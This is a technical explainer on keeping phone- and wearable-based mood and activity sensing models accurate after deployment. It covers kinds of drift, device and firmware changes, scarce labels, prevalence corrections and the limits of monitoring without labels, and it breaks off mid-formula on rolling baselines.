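# Keeping behavioural sensing models accurate over long deployments with little human labelling

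## Behavioural sensing and the work of keeping a model current

Behavioural sensing means inferring people's activities, such as cooking or sleeping, or their states, such as stress or low mood, from data that phones, wearable devices and home sensors collect in the background. Researchers in computing, psychology and psychiatry have worked on it since about 2010, under names including passive sensing, digital phenotyping and personal sensing. A behavioural sensing model is the program that makes the inference. Developers train it on examples labelled with the right answer, then release it to run on unlabelled data.

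A behavioural sensing model tends to lose accuracy after release. People change jobs and buy new phones, manufacturers revise firmware, and a clinic may swap one questionnaire for another. Drift is any change after training in the data a model receives or in what those data mean. To find out whether drift has reduced accuracy, and to repair the model, developers need fresh true labels, the answers used to train and check a model, such as a person's own report, a clinician's rating or an observed activity. Sensors collect data all day with almost no human effort, but a true label usually takes somebody a few minutes, and sometimes an hour with a trained interviewer.

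Behavioural sensing uses ordinary sensors. Location data from a phone give the distance a person travelled, the number of places visited and the time spent at home. Screen and call logs give the timing and length of phone use. Bluetooth scans count the devices nearby, which is a rough measure of how much company a person has. A wristband or watch adds steps, sleep and often heart rate. In the home, motion and door sensors switch between two states when somebody walks past or opens a cupboard. The range of measurements is widening. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) drew more than 200 features from the iPhones and Apple Watches of over 4,000 people, including typing speed, tone of voice and facial expression. The devices computed these features themselves and sent the measurements instead of sound,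 pictures or typed words.

Models infer mood from its statistical association with these signals, none of which measures it. The review *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, for instance, includes a 2018 study of 83 students in which those with depression slept more irregularly, visited fewer places and spent more time stationary.

### From raw stream to flag

Screening university students for low mood with a phone and a wristband is a good worked example, because *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the details of such a set-up. The study followed 497 undergraduates at one American university from 2018 to 2021, for ten weeks each spring, and some took part in more than one year.

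A background app on the student's phone logs location, screen activity, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, while a Fitbit records steps and sleep. Software then reduces each day's data to numbers called features. One feature is minutes at home, where "home" means the place the student visits most between 8 pm and 8 am. Others are distance travelled, number of phone unlocks, length of calls and minutes of sleep. The software calculates these for the morning, afternoon, evening and night, for the whole day, and for the past one and two weeks.

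The software also computes a version of every numeric feature relative to the student's own habits, by subtracting the student's median and dividing by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Four thousand steps then counts as low for a keen walker but normal for someone who seldom goes out. Flat batteries, failed uploads and withdrawn permissions cause missing data. On average, 14.5% of location values were missing, and the team filled the gaps with medians when an algorithm needed complete data.

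Other teams add features for regularity. Lago (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Models for Longitudinal Wearable Sensor Data Analysis*, explains the commonest method, which fits a cosine wave to activity or heart rate:

Y(t) = M + A cos(2πt/τ + φ) + e(t)

Here M is the average level, A the size of the daily swing, φ the timing of the peak, τ the period (usually 24 hours) and e(t) the error. The sensing model can use A and φ as inputs to track a flattening swing or a peak that moves later into the night.

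When a student fills in a questionnaire, the software collects the previous 28 days of features, called the window, into a table with one row per day. The table and the questionnaire result form one training example. The model turns the table into a score. In one of the simpler designs that Xu and colleagues rebuilt, a logistic regression takes the average and trend of each feature over the last two weeks, computes their weighted sum, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the student gets a flag.

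The flag marks a score above a screening cut-off, which can mean only mild symptoms. Xu and colleagues counted a student as a positive case above 2 points out of 12 on the PHQ-4, a four-question weekly scale that covers anxiety as well as depression, or above 13 out of 63 on the longer Beck Depression Inventory at the end of term. About 47% of the weekly reports were above the PHQ-4 cut-off. The sensor data also correlated only weakly with the scores. Sleep duration and night-time phone unlocking had the strongest correlations with the depression labels, but "strongest" meant only a correlation above 0.1.

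Once such a model is in service, it runs without the questionnaire. The software computes a score from the latest 28 days of data and determines whether to raise a flag. The system is meant to work this way, but nothing in its routine operation would reveal a wrong score.

### Where true labels come from

Most mood labels are self-reported. Questionnaires such as the PHQ-8 cover symptoms over the past two weeks, while short prompts during the day record a person's current mood. Clinicians also provide labels by interviewing patients and scoring their symptoms, or by making a diagnosis. For activities in the home, residents can label what they are doing as they do it. Alternatively, they or an outside annotator can label the sensor record afterwards, which can introduce memory errors.

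Collecting labels is slow compared with collecting sensor data. The students in the GLOBEM data gave an average of 11.6 depression labels each, against about 77 days of sensor data a year. Douglas and colleagues asked each participant for roughly 37 hours of assessments over twelve months and paid up to $1,070 for completing everything. Their interviewers had to match expert ratings on practice cases before they started, and a supervisor reviewed interviews with them every week. In a pilot, giving everyone a structured diagnostic interview lengthened the first session from about three hours to about five and a half. The team judged that this would not scale and invited only 240 people to a diagnostic interview in the main study. According to *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety*, repeated prompts have not proved practical for long periods outside research.

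Labels are also more likely to be missing for some people than for others. Xu and colleagues warn that people with severe depressive symptoms may stop answering surveys or charging their phones, so the people whose data matter most for training a screening model are the most likely to drop out.

The labels treated as true are also inexact. When Douglas and colleagues compared a self-report questionnaire with an interviewer's rating from the same day, the totals correlated at 0.81, but answers to individual matching questions correlated at only 0.42 to 0.69, so a model that reproduced one measure perfectly would still disagree with the other.

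### Measuring accuracy

Suppose ten students each have a model score and a questionnaire result. The four with low mood have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six without have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45, the model flags three of the four students with low mood and two of the six without.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with low mood whom the model flags | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
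| Specificity | Share of people without low mood whom the model leaves alone | 4 of 6 = 0.67 |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who do have low mood | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.71 |
| AUROC | Share of pairs (one person with low mood, one without) in which the person with low mood has the higher score | 20 of 24 = 0.83 |

For a yes-or-no task, chance level is 0.5 for both balanced accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). Moving the threshold changes the other four metrics but not AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks people.

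Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to 1,000 people of whom 100 have low mood, it finds 75 of them and wrongly flags 300 others. Precision falls to 0.20, so four flags in five are false. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of these people, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.5. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy because it is robust to uneven groups.

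### General and personal models

A general model applies the same learned rules to everyone, including people whose data was not used to train it. Developers can also fit a personal model to one individual, or adjust a general model with some of that individual's data. *Framework for Ranking Machine Learning Predictions* describes a combination of general and personal models.

The case for personal models is that people differ greatly in behaviour and in illness. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 50 days of features from each of 705 student-years, and it matched other days to the right student-year 46% of the time, compared with about 1 in 700 by chance. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 3,703 people with major depression that found over 1,030 different combinations of symptoms, the most common of which occurred in only 1.8% of the group.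 If one person with depression has insomnia and another sleeps long hours, no single rule about sleep will work for both. Adler and colleagues compare an AUROC of 0.81 from undergraduates on one campus with 0.55 from a larger sample across the United States. Those were different studies with different models, so the gap can't be attributed to differences among people alone, and Adler and colleagues call for a systematic review.

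Personal models are attractive because each is fitted to one person, but this also makes them hard to build. Each has only that person's few labels to learn from, and a test on so little data can overstate the model's accuracy. Personal models also need more upkeep, because a service with a thousand users has a thousand models that can go out of date at different times.

### The maintenance cycle

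The people responsible for a released model keep it accurate by repeating eight jobs for as long as it is in use. The human work consists of engineering, answering prompts, and expert review by clinicians or others who understand what a label means.

1. Collect. Engineers keep the app working on new phones and operating systems, and the people sensed have to charge and wear the devices. Xu and colleagues tested their app on several brands of phone before each year's study and still met battery drain, crashes and failed uploads.
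2. Check data quality. Software can count the gaps, but a person often has to close them. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, three missed daily surveys in a row raised an alert, and staff then phoned or emailed the participant. The losses can be large. *Predicting Depression in Adolescents Using Mobile and Wearable Sensors* started with 55 teenagers and kept 37 after sensor faults, irregular syncing and dropout.
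3. Monitor. Software compares recent inputs and scores with those from the training period, and tracks the error wherever labels exist. Engineers build this once and then look after it. Experts have to say in advance how much extra error is tolerable.
4. Diagnose. Somebody has to work out why the numbers moved, which takes engineering and expert review together. Average daily steps in the GLOBEM data fell by nearly half from the third year, which began just after the lockdown of 2020. The team had also switched to a newer Fitbit that year, so the drop had two possible causes. It compared the two devices, found no significant difference in accuracy, and could put the fall down to the students' lives.
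5. Relabel. The people sensed answer prompts or questionnaires, and clinicians rate some of them. Engineers can reduce the number of questions by choosing when to ask and whom.
6. Update. Engineers retrain the model, move its threshold or adjust it to each person. Once new labels are in hand this is almost wholly engineering and computing time.
7. Test. Engineers compare the new version with the old one on labels that played no part in the update. Experts then judge the errors that remain, since a missed case and a false flag do different kinds of harm.
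8. Release. Engineers ship the new version and keep the old one ready to restore. Whoever is answerable for the system signs it off, and staff who act on the flags need to hear if a score now means something else.

Monitoring, updating and testing all use the labels that the fifth job brings in. A deployment's label budget is the number of true labels it can collect in a given period. If 300 users each answer one questionnaire a month, the budget is 300 labels a month, and faster engineering does not increase it. Each label used for training is no longer available for testing.

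### An early version of the cycle: the smart home

Smart-home researchers ran into this problem early because every home is in effect a new deployment, with its own floor plan, sensor positions and residents' habits. Hiremath and Plötz (2023) argue in *The Lifespan of Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes* that, because of these differences, no off-the-shelf model will work in a private home without adjustment. They also set out the stages a custom model should go through.

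A resident moves into a home that has motion and door sensors but no activity model. In the first phase, called bootstrapping, the system collects unlabelled data, finds the most frequent movement patterns, and asks the resident to name only those. This produces a limited model that can recognise, say, sleeping. The second phase, updating, continues indefinitely. The model has to learn new activities, such as leaving home in a household where that is rare, and new forms of old ones, as when a resident who used to relax with a book starts to take naps, without losing its ability to recognise earlier ones. Alongside updating, the system carries out routine discovery, looking for regular sequences of activities so that it can alert a resident or caregiver when, for example, someone forgets their medicine.

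The 2023 article is a plan and reports no experiment. Of the eight jobs, it covers collecting, relabelling and updating, but it omits a separate test of each new version before it replaces the old one. Hiremath and Plötz then built the updating phase in *Maintenance Required* (2024). For two weeks, the system groups short runs of sensor events into typical movements, or action units. Over the next two weeks, it finds sequences of units that occur at least five times and has the resident label them. It then retrains every two weeks, using the first model's detections as training labels.

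The method was tested on existing recordings from three homes. In the simplest, with one resident, a period of sleep in the last test covered 7.1 action units on average, of which the first model found 4.1 and the third version 5.6. In a home where a pet kept setting off the motion sensors, sleep covered 10.6 units, and the third version found 1.8 where the first had found none. In a home with two residents and a pet, the updated model found 0.3 units out of 6.6. Updating helped, but in the two harder homes the logs would be of little use to a caregiver. The method also treats the first model's activity names as correct, so an early mistake passes into every later version.

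With more recent methods, a new resident may no longer have to wait four weeks for a first model, though the model still needs updating afterwards. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (Dhekane and Ploetz, 2025) describes a method that needs no sensor data from the new home for training. Software writes a short text summary of each stretch of sensor events (time, duration, rooms, most active sensors) and picks the activity whose one-sentence description is closest in meaning. Accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 across six datasets, and a few labelled examples from residents raised performance significantly in five of them. Someone still has to write the activity descriptions and supply the layout of the home. *TRACE* (2026) uses a large language model to weigh the outputs of other recognisers against the household's context. It can only sometimes identify activities in an unfamiliar home, and its built-in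 assumptions about the household may become outdated.

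## What changes after deployment, and what unlabelled data can reveal

When a deployed model's scores shift, the right fix depends on the cause. If more people now have low mood, the model may need only a new threshold. If a software update has changed how a watch measures sleep, engineers have to convert the sleep data. If a person's habits no longer relate to their mood in the same way, the model needs new ground-truth labels. Any of these can shift the scores by the same amount, so the size of the shift doesn't identify the cause.

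### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the sensor inputs, such as a student's last 28 days of features, and Y for the label, such as low mood or no low mood. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the probability of each combination of the two. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives two equivalent ways to split it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each pattern of sensor inputs occurs, and P(Y) is how common the condition is, in this case low mood. P(Y|X), which a sensing model estimates, is the chance that someone with a given input pattern has low mood. P(X|Y), the condition's sensor signature, is the distribution of input patterns among people with low mood, or among people without it.

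In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model to screen for low mood on students who live on campus, and a second university uses it for students who commute, so long daily journeys become common. P(Y|X) is unchanged if a commuter is as likely to have low mood as a campus student with the same pattern of travel, sleep and phone use, though the model may have seen few such patterns in training. Covariate shift arises mostly between people and between settings, but it can also occur within one person, for example on a long holiday.

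Whether winter causes covariate shift depends partly on what the model measures. Four thousand steps may point to low mood on a July day but not on an icy January day. If the model receives only step counts, winter changes P(Y|X), so this is not covariate shift. If it also receives the temperature, winter only makes cold days with few steps more common, which is covariate shift.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the share of students with low mood might rise from 10% to 20% before examinations, while low mood still shows up as the same short sleep and long evenings at home. Label shift is common between settings, since a counselling clinic has a higher share of depressed people than a lecture hall. It also happens within one person, between a good year and a bad one. Examinations are a borderline case because they also keep students without low mood up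 late, which changes P(X|Y) for that group.

P(Y|X) also changes under label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is usually a weak sign of pneumonia but a much stronger one in an epidemic. Pneumonia causes coughing just as it did before, but more people have it.

In concept shift, the same sensor data come to correspond to different labels because the sensor signature of a label has changed, so P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) both differ from before. For example, a student who takes a night job sleeps by day and stays in one place all evening. Last term that pattern went with her low moods, but this term it goes with her work schedule. Treatment can cause both label shift and concept shift. A medicine can make low mood rarer, which is label shift, and also lengthen the sleep of people who still have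 low moods, which is concept shift.

Concept shift can occur between people or within one person over time. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) points out that two residents can make coffee in very different ways, so opening a cupboard door may signal coffee in one home and breakfast cereal in another. To study individuals over time, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, fitted a separate model to each of 11 adults with recurrent depression who had rated their symptoms daily for up to a year. They trained each model on at least 60 days, tested it on the next 30, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the person's average rating during training. Linear models beat the baseline for eight of the 11 people, and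 nonlinear models beat it for a different set of eight. The team argues that such results can be unstable because routines, treatment, seasons and life events change what a sensor reading means for the same person. That is plausible, but the study did not isolate this as the cause, and short records with noisy ratings would also give uneven results.

Drift researchers often call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift, terms that *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains. Neither necessarily makes a model less accurate. Drift is harmful when it raises a model's error beyond a tolerance set in advance. For example, if a phone update changes the call data but the model gives that data no weight, the inputs drift and accuracy does not change.

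### Instrument change

Instrument change is a change in hardware, firmware, operating system, app or questionnaire that alters the data without any change in the person. It can resemble any of the shifts above. For example, if a watch starts to undercount steps, low counts become more common and each one becomes a weaker sign of inactivity. Instrument change occurs between people who own different devices, between settings that issue different devices, and within one person on the day a device updates.

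Manufacturers often give no notice of changes to their devices. Quinn, Chung and Glass (2022), in *Automated selection of changepoints using empirical P-values and trimming*, analysed Fitbit data that 298 adults recorded between 2015 and 2019, taking the median across users for each day. Median deep sleep fell by five to six hours after 19 July 2017, then rebounded more than once. Light sleep jumped on six dates between July 2017 and February 2018. One jump happened during the release of a firmware update for one model, and two coincided with faults that users had reported in online forums. The team found no public explanation for others.

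An instrument change can also improve accuracy. In April 2015 Fitbit began to count "active minutes" only when activity lasted at least ten minutes. *Validation of the Fitbit Zip for monitoring physical activity among free-living adolescents* compared the device with a research-grade monitor in three groups of teenagers, one studied before the change and two after it. The Fitbit greatly overestimated vigorous activity in the first group and agreed much better with the monitor in the later two. A model trained on the old numbers would still have registered the more accurate ones as a fall in activity.

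Even past data may change. 9to5Mac reported that the research fellow Hassan Dawood exported heart-rate variability data for the same days from his Apple Watch in September 2020 and again in April 2021, and that his collaborator JP Onnela found the two exports differed. According to AppleInsider, Apple replied that it does not apply algorithm changes to past data and suggested that third-party export apps might cause such problems. The cause remains unresolved in that account. Keeping the original export lets a team avoid retraining on altered values for days it has already used.

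A user who upgrades to a new watch partway through a deployment could show a jump in several features on the first morning. For example, the Series 12 watch that Apple (2026) announced measures heart rate every five seconds and heart-rate variability up to 24 times more often than before. It also reports variability as two separate numbers and has a redesigned pedometer model.

A sensing model can lose an input entirely when phone permissions change. In October 2018 Google restricted which apps in its Play Store could read call logs and text messages. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, told developers that Google would remove apps that asked for this access without submitting a declaration form. Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop* (2020) reported that the number of apps with access then fell by 98%. To ask for these data, an app must be the phone's default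 handler for calls, texts or the assistant, which a background sensing app seldom is. Location is less restricted, but *Intelligent Sensing to Inform and Learn* notes that apps sometimes have to ask again for permission to record it, so the data can stop if a user dismisses the pop-up.

Operating system updates do not always affect how much data is missing. *Combining Experience Sampling and Mobile Sensing for Digital Phenotyping With m-Path Sense* reports a test with 104 participants in which gaps averaged 5.6 days in total on Android phones and about 1.8 weeks on iPhones. It found no significant difference between older and newer versions of either system.

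Sometimes device and behaviour change together. A woman who takes up running may buy a better watch for it. Her step count then rises both because she moves more and because the watch counts differently, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from her data alone.

### Missing data that carry information

Missing data are informative when the chance that a reading is missing depends on the label. For example, a person entering a depressive episode may leave their watch uncharged for a week, so it records nothing while they have symptoms. Schreynemackers and colleagues used such gaps as evidence by giving their models daily indicators of sensor dropout and of runs of days without data.

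Gaps also have ordinary causes, which differ between people. *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping* pooled data from 211 participants in six studies. Android users had more missing location data than iPhone users, Black participants had more missing accelerometer data, and gaps increased by 0.5% to 0.9% a week. A model that learned to treat gaps as a symptom could therefore flag people because of their phone or race, and would flag more of them as a deployment went on.

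Collecting labels may affect how much sensor data is missing. *Understanding the Predictors of Missing Location Data to Inform Smartphone Study Design* found that 63% of the intended hours had no location data, and that the record was most complete in the hour before and after a person answered a survey. Training examples cluster around survey answers, so a model may learn from unusually complete data and then receive patchier data once the surveys stop. This change of setting, from study to service, happens at every release.

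Researchers often cannot tell whether a gap in the data is informative. *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex* acknowledges that a day with no recorded phone use may mean that a teenager stayed off the phone, which could be a symptom or a healthy choice, or that the app failed or the teenager deleted it. Apple's HealthKit, the software through which iPhone apps read health data, does not record when data are missing, so Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, had to devise rules for guessing when their 11,894 participants were sitting still and when they had put the device down.

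### Changes in how people answer

Questionnaire labels can drift too. Let Y be a person's real state and Y* the answer they give on a questionnaire. If P(Y*|Y) changes, the labels change even when mood and sensor data do not. A student who answers the same four questions every week may learn that a high total prompts a call from the counselling service, and begin to understate her symptoms. At the PHQ-4 cut-off that Xu and colleagues used, a drop in the total from 3 to 2 changes the label from positive to negative.

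This kind of change happens most easily within one person, through habit, tiredness or a new idea of what counts as a bad week. It can also happen between settings, for instance if a nurse reads the questions aloud in one clinic and patients answer on a phone in another. Swapping the questionnaire is an instrument change instead. For example, Schreynemackers and colleagues used the two questions of the PHQ-2, a short depression scale, but had people answer each on a line from 0 to 10. Their totals range from 0 to 20 instead of the standard 0 to 6, and no simple rule converts one into the other.

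Therapy can make it hard to tell a change in mood from a change in how a person reports it. A man who learns in treatment to recognise his low moods may report more of them, so his rising score could mean that he is getting worse or that he is describing the same state more accurately. New answers to the same questionnaire cannot reveal a change in how he answers, because that change affects them too. The change also looks exactly like concept shift in the data. Engineers need another measure that did not change at the same time, such as a clinician's interview.

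### When the change is the thing being sensed

Engineers detect drift by looking for departures from past data, and a mood screener looks for much the same departures. A man who spends twice as long at home as he did last month may have retired, broken an ankle or become depressed. Engineers who treat the change as drift and adjust the model until his scores return to normal may hide the evidence of a depression, but if he has only retired, leaving the model unchanged may produce a false alarm every week.

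The same problem occurs with whole populations. Take a screener with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, used where 10% of people have low mood. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of people it flags:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Here that is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 17%. Some months later the screener flags 24%. Either of two different events would produce that figure.

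| Per 1,000 people | At release | Prevalence has doubled | False positives have risen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with low mood | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, with low mood | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, without low mood | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| Total flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |
| Precision | 47% | 67% | 33% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

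The flag rate is 24% whether prevalence has doubled or false positives have risen. If prevalence has doubled, the screener works as well as before and twice as many people need help. If false positives have risen, no more people are ill than before and two in three flags are wrong. The choice of tolerance also matters. In the table, the rise in false positives lowers precision by 14 points but balanced accuracy by only four, so it would go undetected with a tolerance of five points on balanced accuracy.

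### Correcting for label shift

If engineers assume that the change is label shift, they can work back from the flag rate to the prevalence. Epidemiologists do this with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive by solving the flag-rate formula for prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

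For the screener this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%, which is right if prevalence really has doubled. If the false-positive rate has instead risen from 10% to 17.8%, the true prevalence is still 10% and the estimate is double the true value. Using 17.8% in the formula would give the correct 10%, but nobody can work out the new false-positive rate from the flags.

Edwards and colleagues stress that the estimator needs sensitivity and specificity values that carry over to the new setting. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The specificity came from an earlier study in which 31 of 32 people without HIV tested negative. If one more of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

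If the formula gives an impossible prevalence, something other than prevalence must have changed. With its original sensitivity and specificity, the screener would flag between 10% of people (if nobody had low mood) and 80% (if everybody did). If it began to flag 7%, the formula would give a prevalence of −4%, so label shift alone could not explain the change. A rise to 24% is well within the possible range, so this check cannot show whether anything besides prevalence has changed.

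Lipton and colleagues extended the correction to any number of labels with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation. It uses labelled data from training to build a confusion matrix, C, which records how often each pair of model answer and true label occurs. It then measures μ, how often the model gives each answer on the new, unlabelled data, and solves C w = μ. For each label, w gives the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. The method requires that the sensor signature of each label is unchanged, that the training data include every label that now occurs, and that C is invertible, which fails if the model cannot distinguish between two labels at all. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated.

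For the screener, the weights are 2 for low mood and 0.89 for its absence. Engineers can update individual predictions by multiplying the odds of low mood by 2/0.89, or 2.25. For a flagged person, this raises the probability from 47% to 67%, which is correct if prevalence has doubled. If false positives have risen instead, the true probability has fallen to 33%, so the correction makes staff more confident in flags that have become less reliable.

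About 50 true labels from flagged people would separate the two cases. About 33 of the 50 would have low mood if precision were 67%, and about 17 would if it were 33%. Either count has a standard deviation of roughly 3.3, so the midpoint of 25 is 2.5 standard deviations from both. If engineers took 26 or more as a sign of doubled prevalence, and 24 or fewer as a sign of extra false positives, they would get a wrong or tied result only about 1% of the time. The labels also give a lower bound on prevalence without any assumption about drift. If 67% of the 24% of people who are flagged have low mood, then at least 16% of everybody does.

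Fifty labels are enough only because the two values are far apart. Telling a precision of 47% from one of 33% with similar confidence would take about 310 labels. In a service with 300 users, 72 would have a flag, so seven in ten of them would have to answer to supply even 50 labels. If people with low mood answer less often than others, the count will be too low.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

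The flag rate is a single number, but the sensors supply thousands of others, which can rule out some explanations. Under pure label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old patterns in new proportions, here 20% low-mood and 80% other. If no such mixture fits the inputs, something else has changed. But inputs alone cannot, in general, reveal concept shift.

1. Without new labels, engineers have the old joint distribution P(X,Y), the new inputs P(X), and whatever software can compute from them, such as scores, flags, the model's confidence, or the disagreement between several models.
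2. The model's error also depends on the new P(Y|X). For each pattern of inputs, the error is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, and the overall error is the average over all patterns, weighted by how common each one is.
3. The same new inputs are compatible with more than one version of P(Y|X), including some under which the model is accurate and some under which it is not.
4. In two populations with identical inputs, any monitor that uses only inputs raises the alarm equally often.

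No such monitor can therefore be reliable in both populations. It will either miss the failure in one or raise a false alarm in the other.

If labels are unavailable, the premise most open to dispute is that the same inputs fit several versions of P(Y|X). Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that it holds when nothing limits the kind of shift. They construct two populations with the same inputs. Labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations in one region of the input space, but in another region only one population contains the condition. In a mood screener, that second region might be students who sleep by day, who have low mood in one population and night jobs in the other. More unlabelled data cannot distinguish the populations, because their inputs are the same. For models that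 return several plausible labels when uncertain, Han and colleagues show that any rule reliable in both populations must return needlessly long lists in one of them. A labelled sample from the new population solves the problem, though halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that old labelled data and new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if a further assumption fixes a single P(Y|X) for them. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, provided the new data stay within the range of the old.

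The argument is a general one, and monitoring can still work in many actual cases because concept shift often comes with a change in inputs, which engineers can detect. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised detectors rely on this link and miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark with the same result in practice. More elaborate monitors have the same limit. The one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is designed to ignore harmless changes by measuring how far several models disagree, but it is meant to raise an alarm only when the inputs have also changed.

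Garg and colleagues' method estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled new data. It finds the confidence level below which the share of old cases equals the old error rate, then takes the share of new cases below that level as the new error rate. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if students with night jobs produce the same inputs as students with low mood, the model's confidence and the estimate stay the same even if the model makes more errors.

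### Assumptions and cross-checks in place of labels

The argument no longer applies if engineers can assume that only one kind of shift occurs. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that if P(X|Y) is fixed, an assumption known as label shift, any change in the inputs must come from a change in how common the label is. The Rogan-Gladen correction is then valid. But *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under the conditions it considers, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two assumptions fit the same inputs but imply different error rates for every classifier.

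For the screener, different assumptions about what changed give very different estimates of prevalence, even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose its flag is the only input and the flag rate is 24%. If the engineers assume covariate shift, 47% of flagged people and 2.4% of unflagged people still have low mood, as at release, so the estimated prevalence is 13%. If they assume label shift, it is 20%. If they assume that only the false positive rate has risen, it is 10%.

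Knowing the direction of causation sometimes helps with the choice. Lipton and colleagues recommend assuming label shift where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. With mood, causation can run both ways, since low mood keeps people at home and being stuck at home can also lower mood. Label shift is easier to defend for a short period in which devices, routines and the user group are all known to be stable.

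Comparing several sensors is a good way to detect instrument faults. In the Fitbit data that Quinn and colleagues studied, deep and light sleep jumped while total sleep did not, which suggests that people slept as before but the software divided the night differently. A phone's record of night-time use could serve as a similar check on a wristband. But agreement between sensors does not show that a change is a symptom, because a new job can alter sleep, travel and phone use all at once. Sensors can also disagree when none of them is faulty. *From Patterns to Deviations* (2026), which used Fitbit and phone data from more than 500 students, found only weak correlations between departures from routine in activity, sleep and communication, so it is not unusual for someone's sleep to worsen while everything else looks normal.

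Requiring a change to last filters out isolated bad nights and flat batteries. *From Patterns to Deviations* does this by counting consecutive days on which a person departs from their own recent behaviour, so a week of late nights scores higher than a single late night. However, a lasting change can still come from a firmware update or a new job. Waiting for confirmation also delays help for somebody who is getting worse. Because the streaks are calculated from the sensor data, a model can predict them well and still give no information about mood.

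Comparing a person with peers is the best of these checks for faults that affect many devices. One user might lose hours of deep sleep after the birth of a child, but such personal events would not make the median across dozens of users fall by five hours overnight. Quinn and colleagues added a test for the shape of the change. Their software fits one straight line or seasonal curve across a suspected break, then fits separate ones on either side. It discards the break if the error of the single fit is less than 20% larger than that of the best separate fits. This removes gradual or seasonal changes, which they attribute mainly to behaviour, and leaves sudden jumps, which may have technical causes.

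The assumption that technical changes are sudden and behavioural changes gradual does not always hold. Manufacturers may release an update to different users over days or weeks, which makes a technical change look gradual, and a lockdown or the start of term can change a whole population's behaviour overnight. The group median is also unreliable when it comes from few people, as in the early part of the Fitbit study, when as few as seven users contributed sleep data on a given day. Even with enough people, a group median cannot reveal a concept shift in one person.

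Together, the checks can make one explanation much more likely. If the rise from 17% to 24% began in the week of a watch update, affected only owners of that watch, and came entirely from sleep features, an engineer can reasonably suspect false positives. This reasoning relies on the update's date, which comes from outside the sensor data, and on the assumption that owners of other watches are otherwise similar. The checks are less useful if a university moves its teaching online and every sensor shows everyone spending more time at home for months. Staying home all day is then no longer a sign of low mood, but low mood may also have become more common. The four checks can't show how much of the rise in flags comes from the change in routine and how much from worse mood, so the engineers have to ask people how they are.

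### Baselines that move with the person

Many systems compare people with their own past behaviour instead of with a population. Apple's new watch compares overnight heart-rate variability with a personal baseline, and the models in *From Patterns to Deviations* use rolling baselines of the last 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. A rolling baseline adapts to a new job or a new watch without human work, but it can also hide a slow decline by adapting to it.

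Consider a man who walks 8,000 steps a day, with a normal day-to-day standard deviation of 1,500, and who starts to lose 20 steps a day. After 200 days he walks 4,000. Against a baseline fixed at the start he crosses a threshold of two standard deviations (3,000 steps) on day 150. Against a rolling 28-day average he never comes near it. If steps fall by d a day, the average of the previous W days exceeds today's expected count by

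d × (W + 1) / 2

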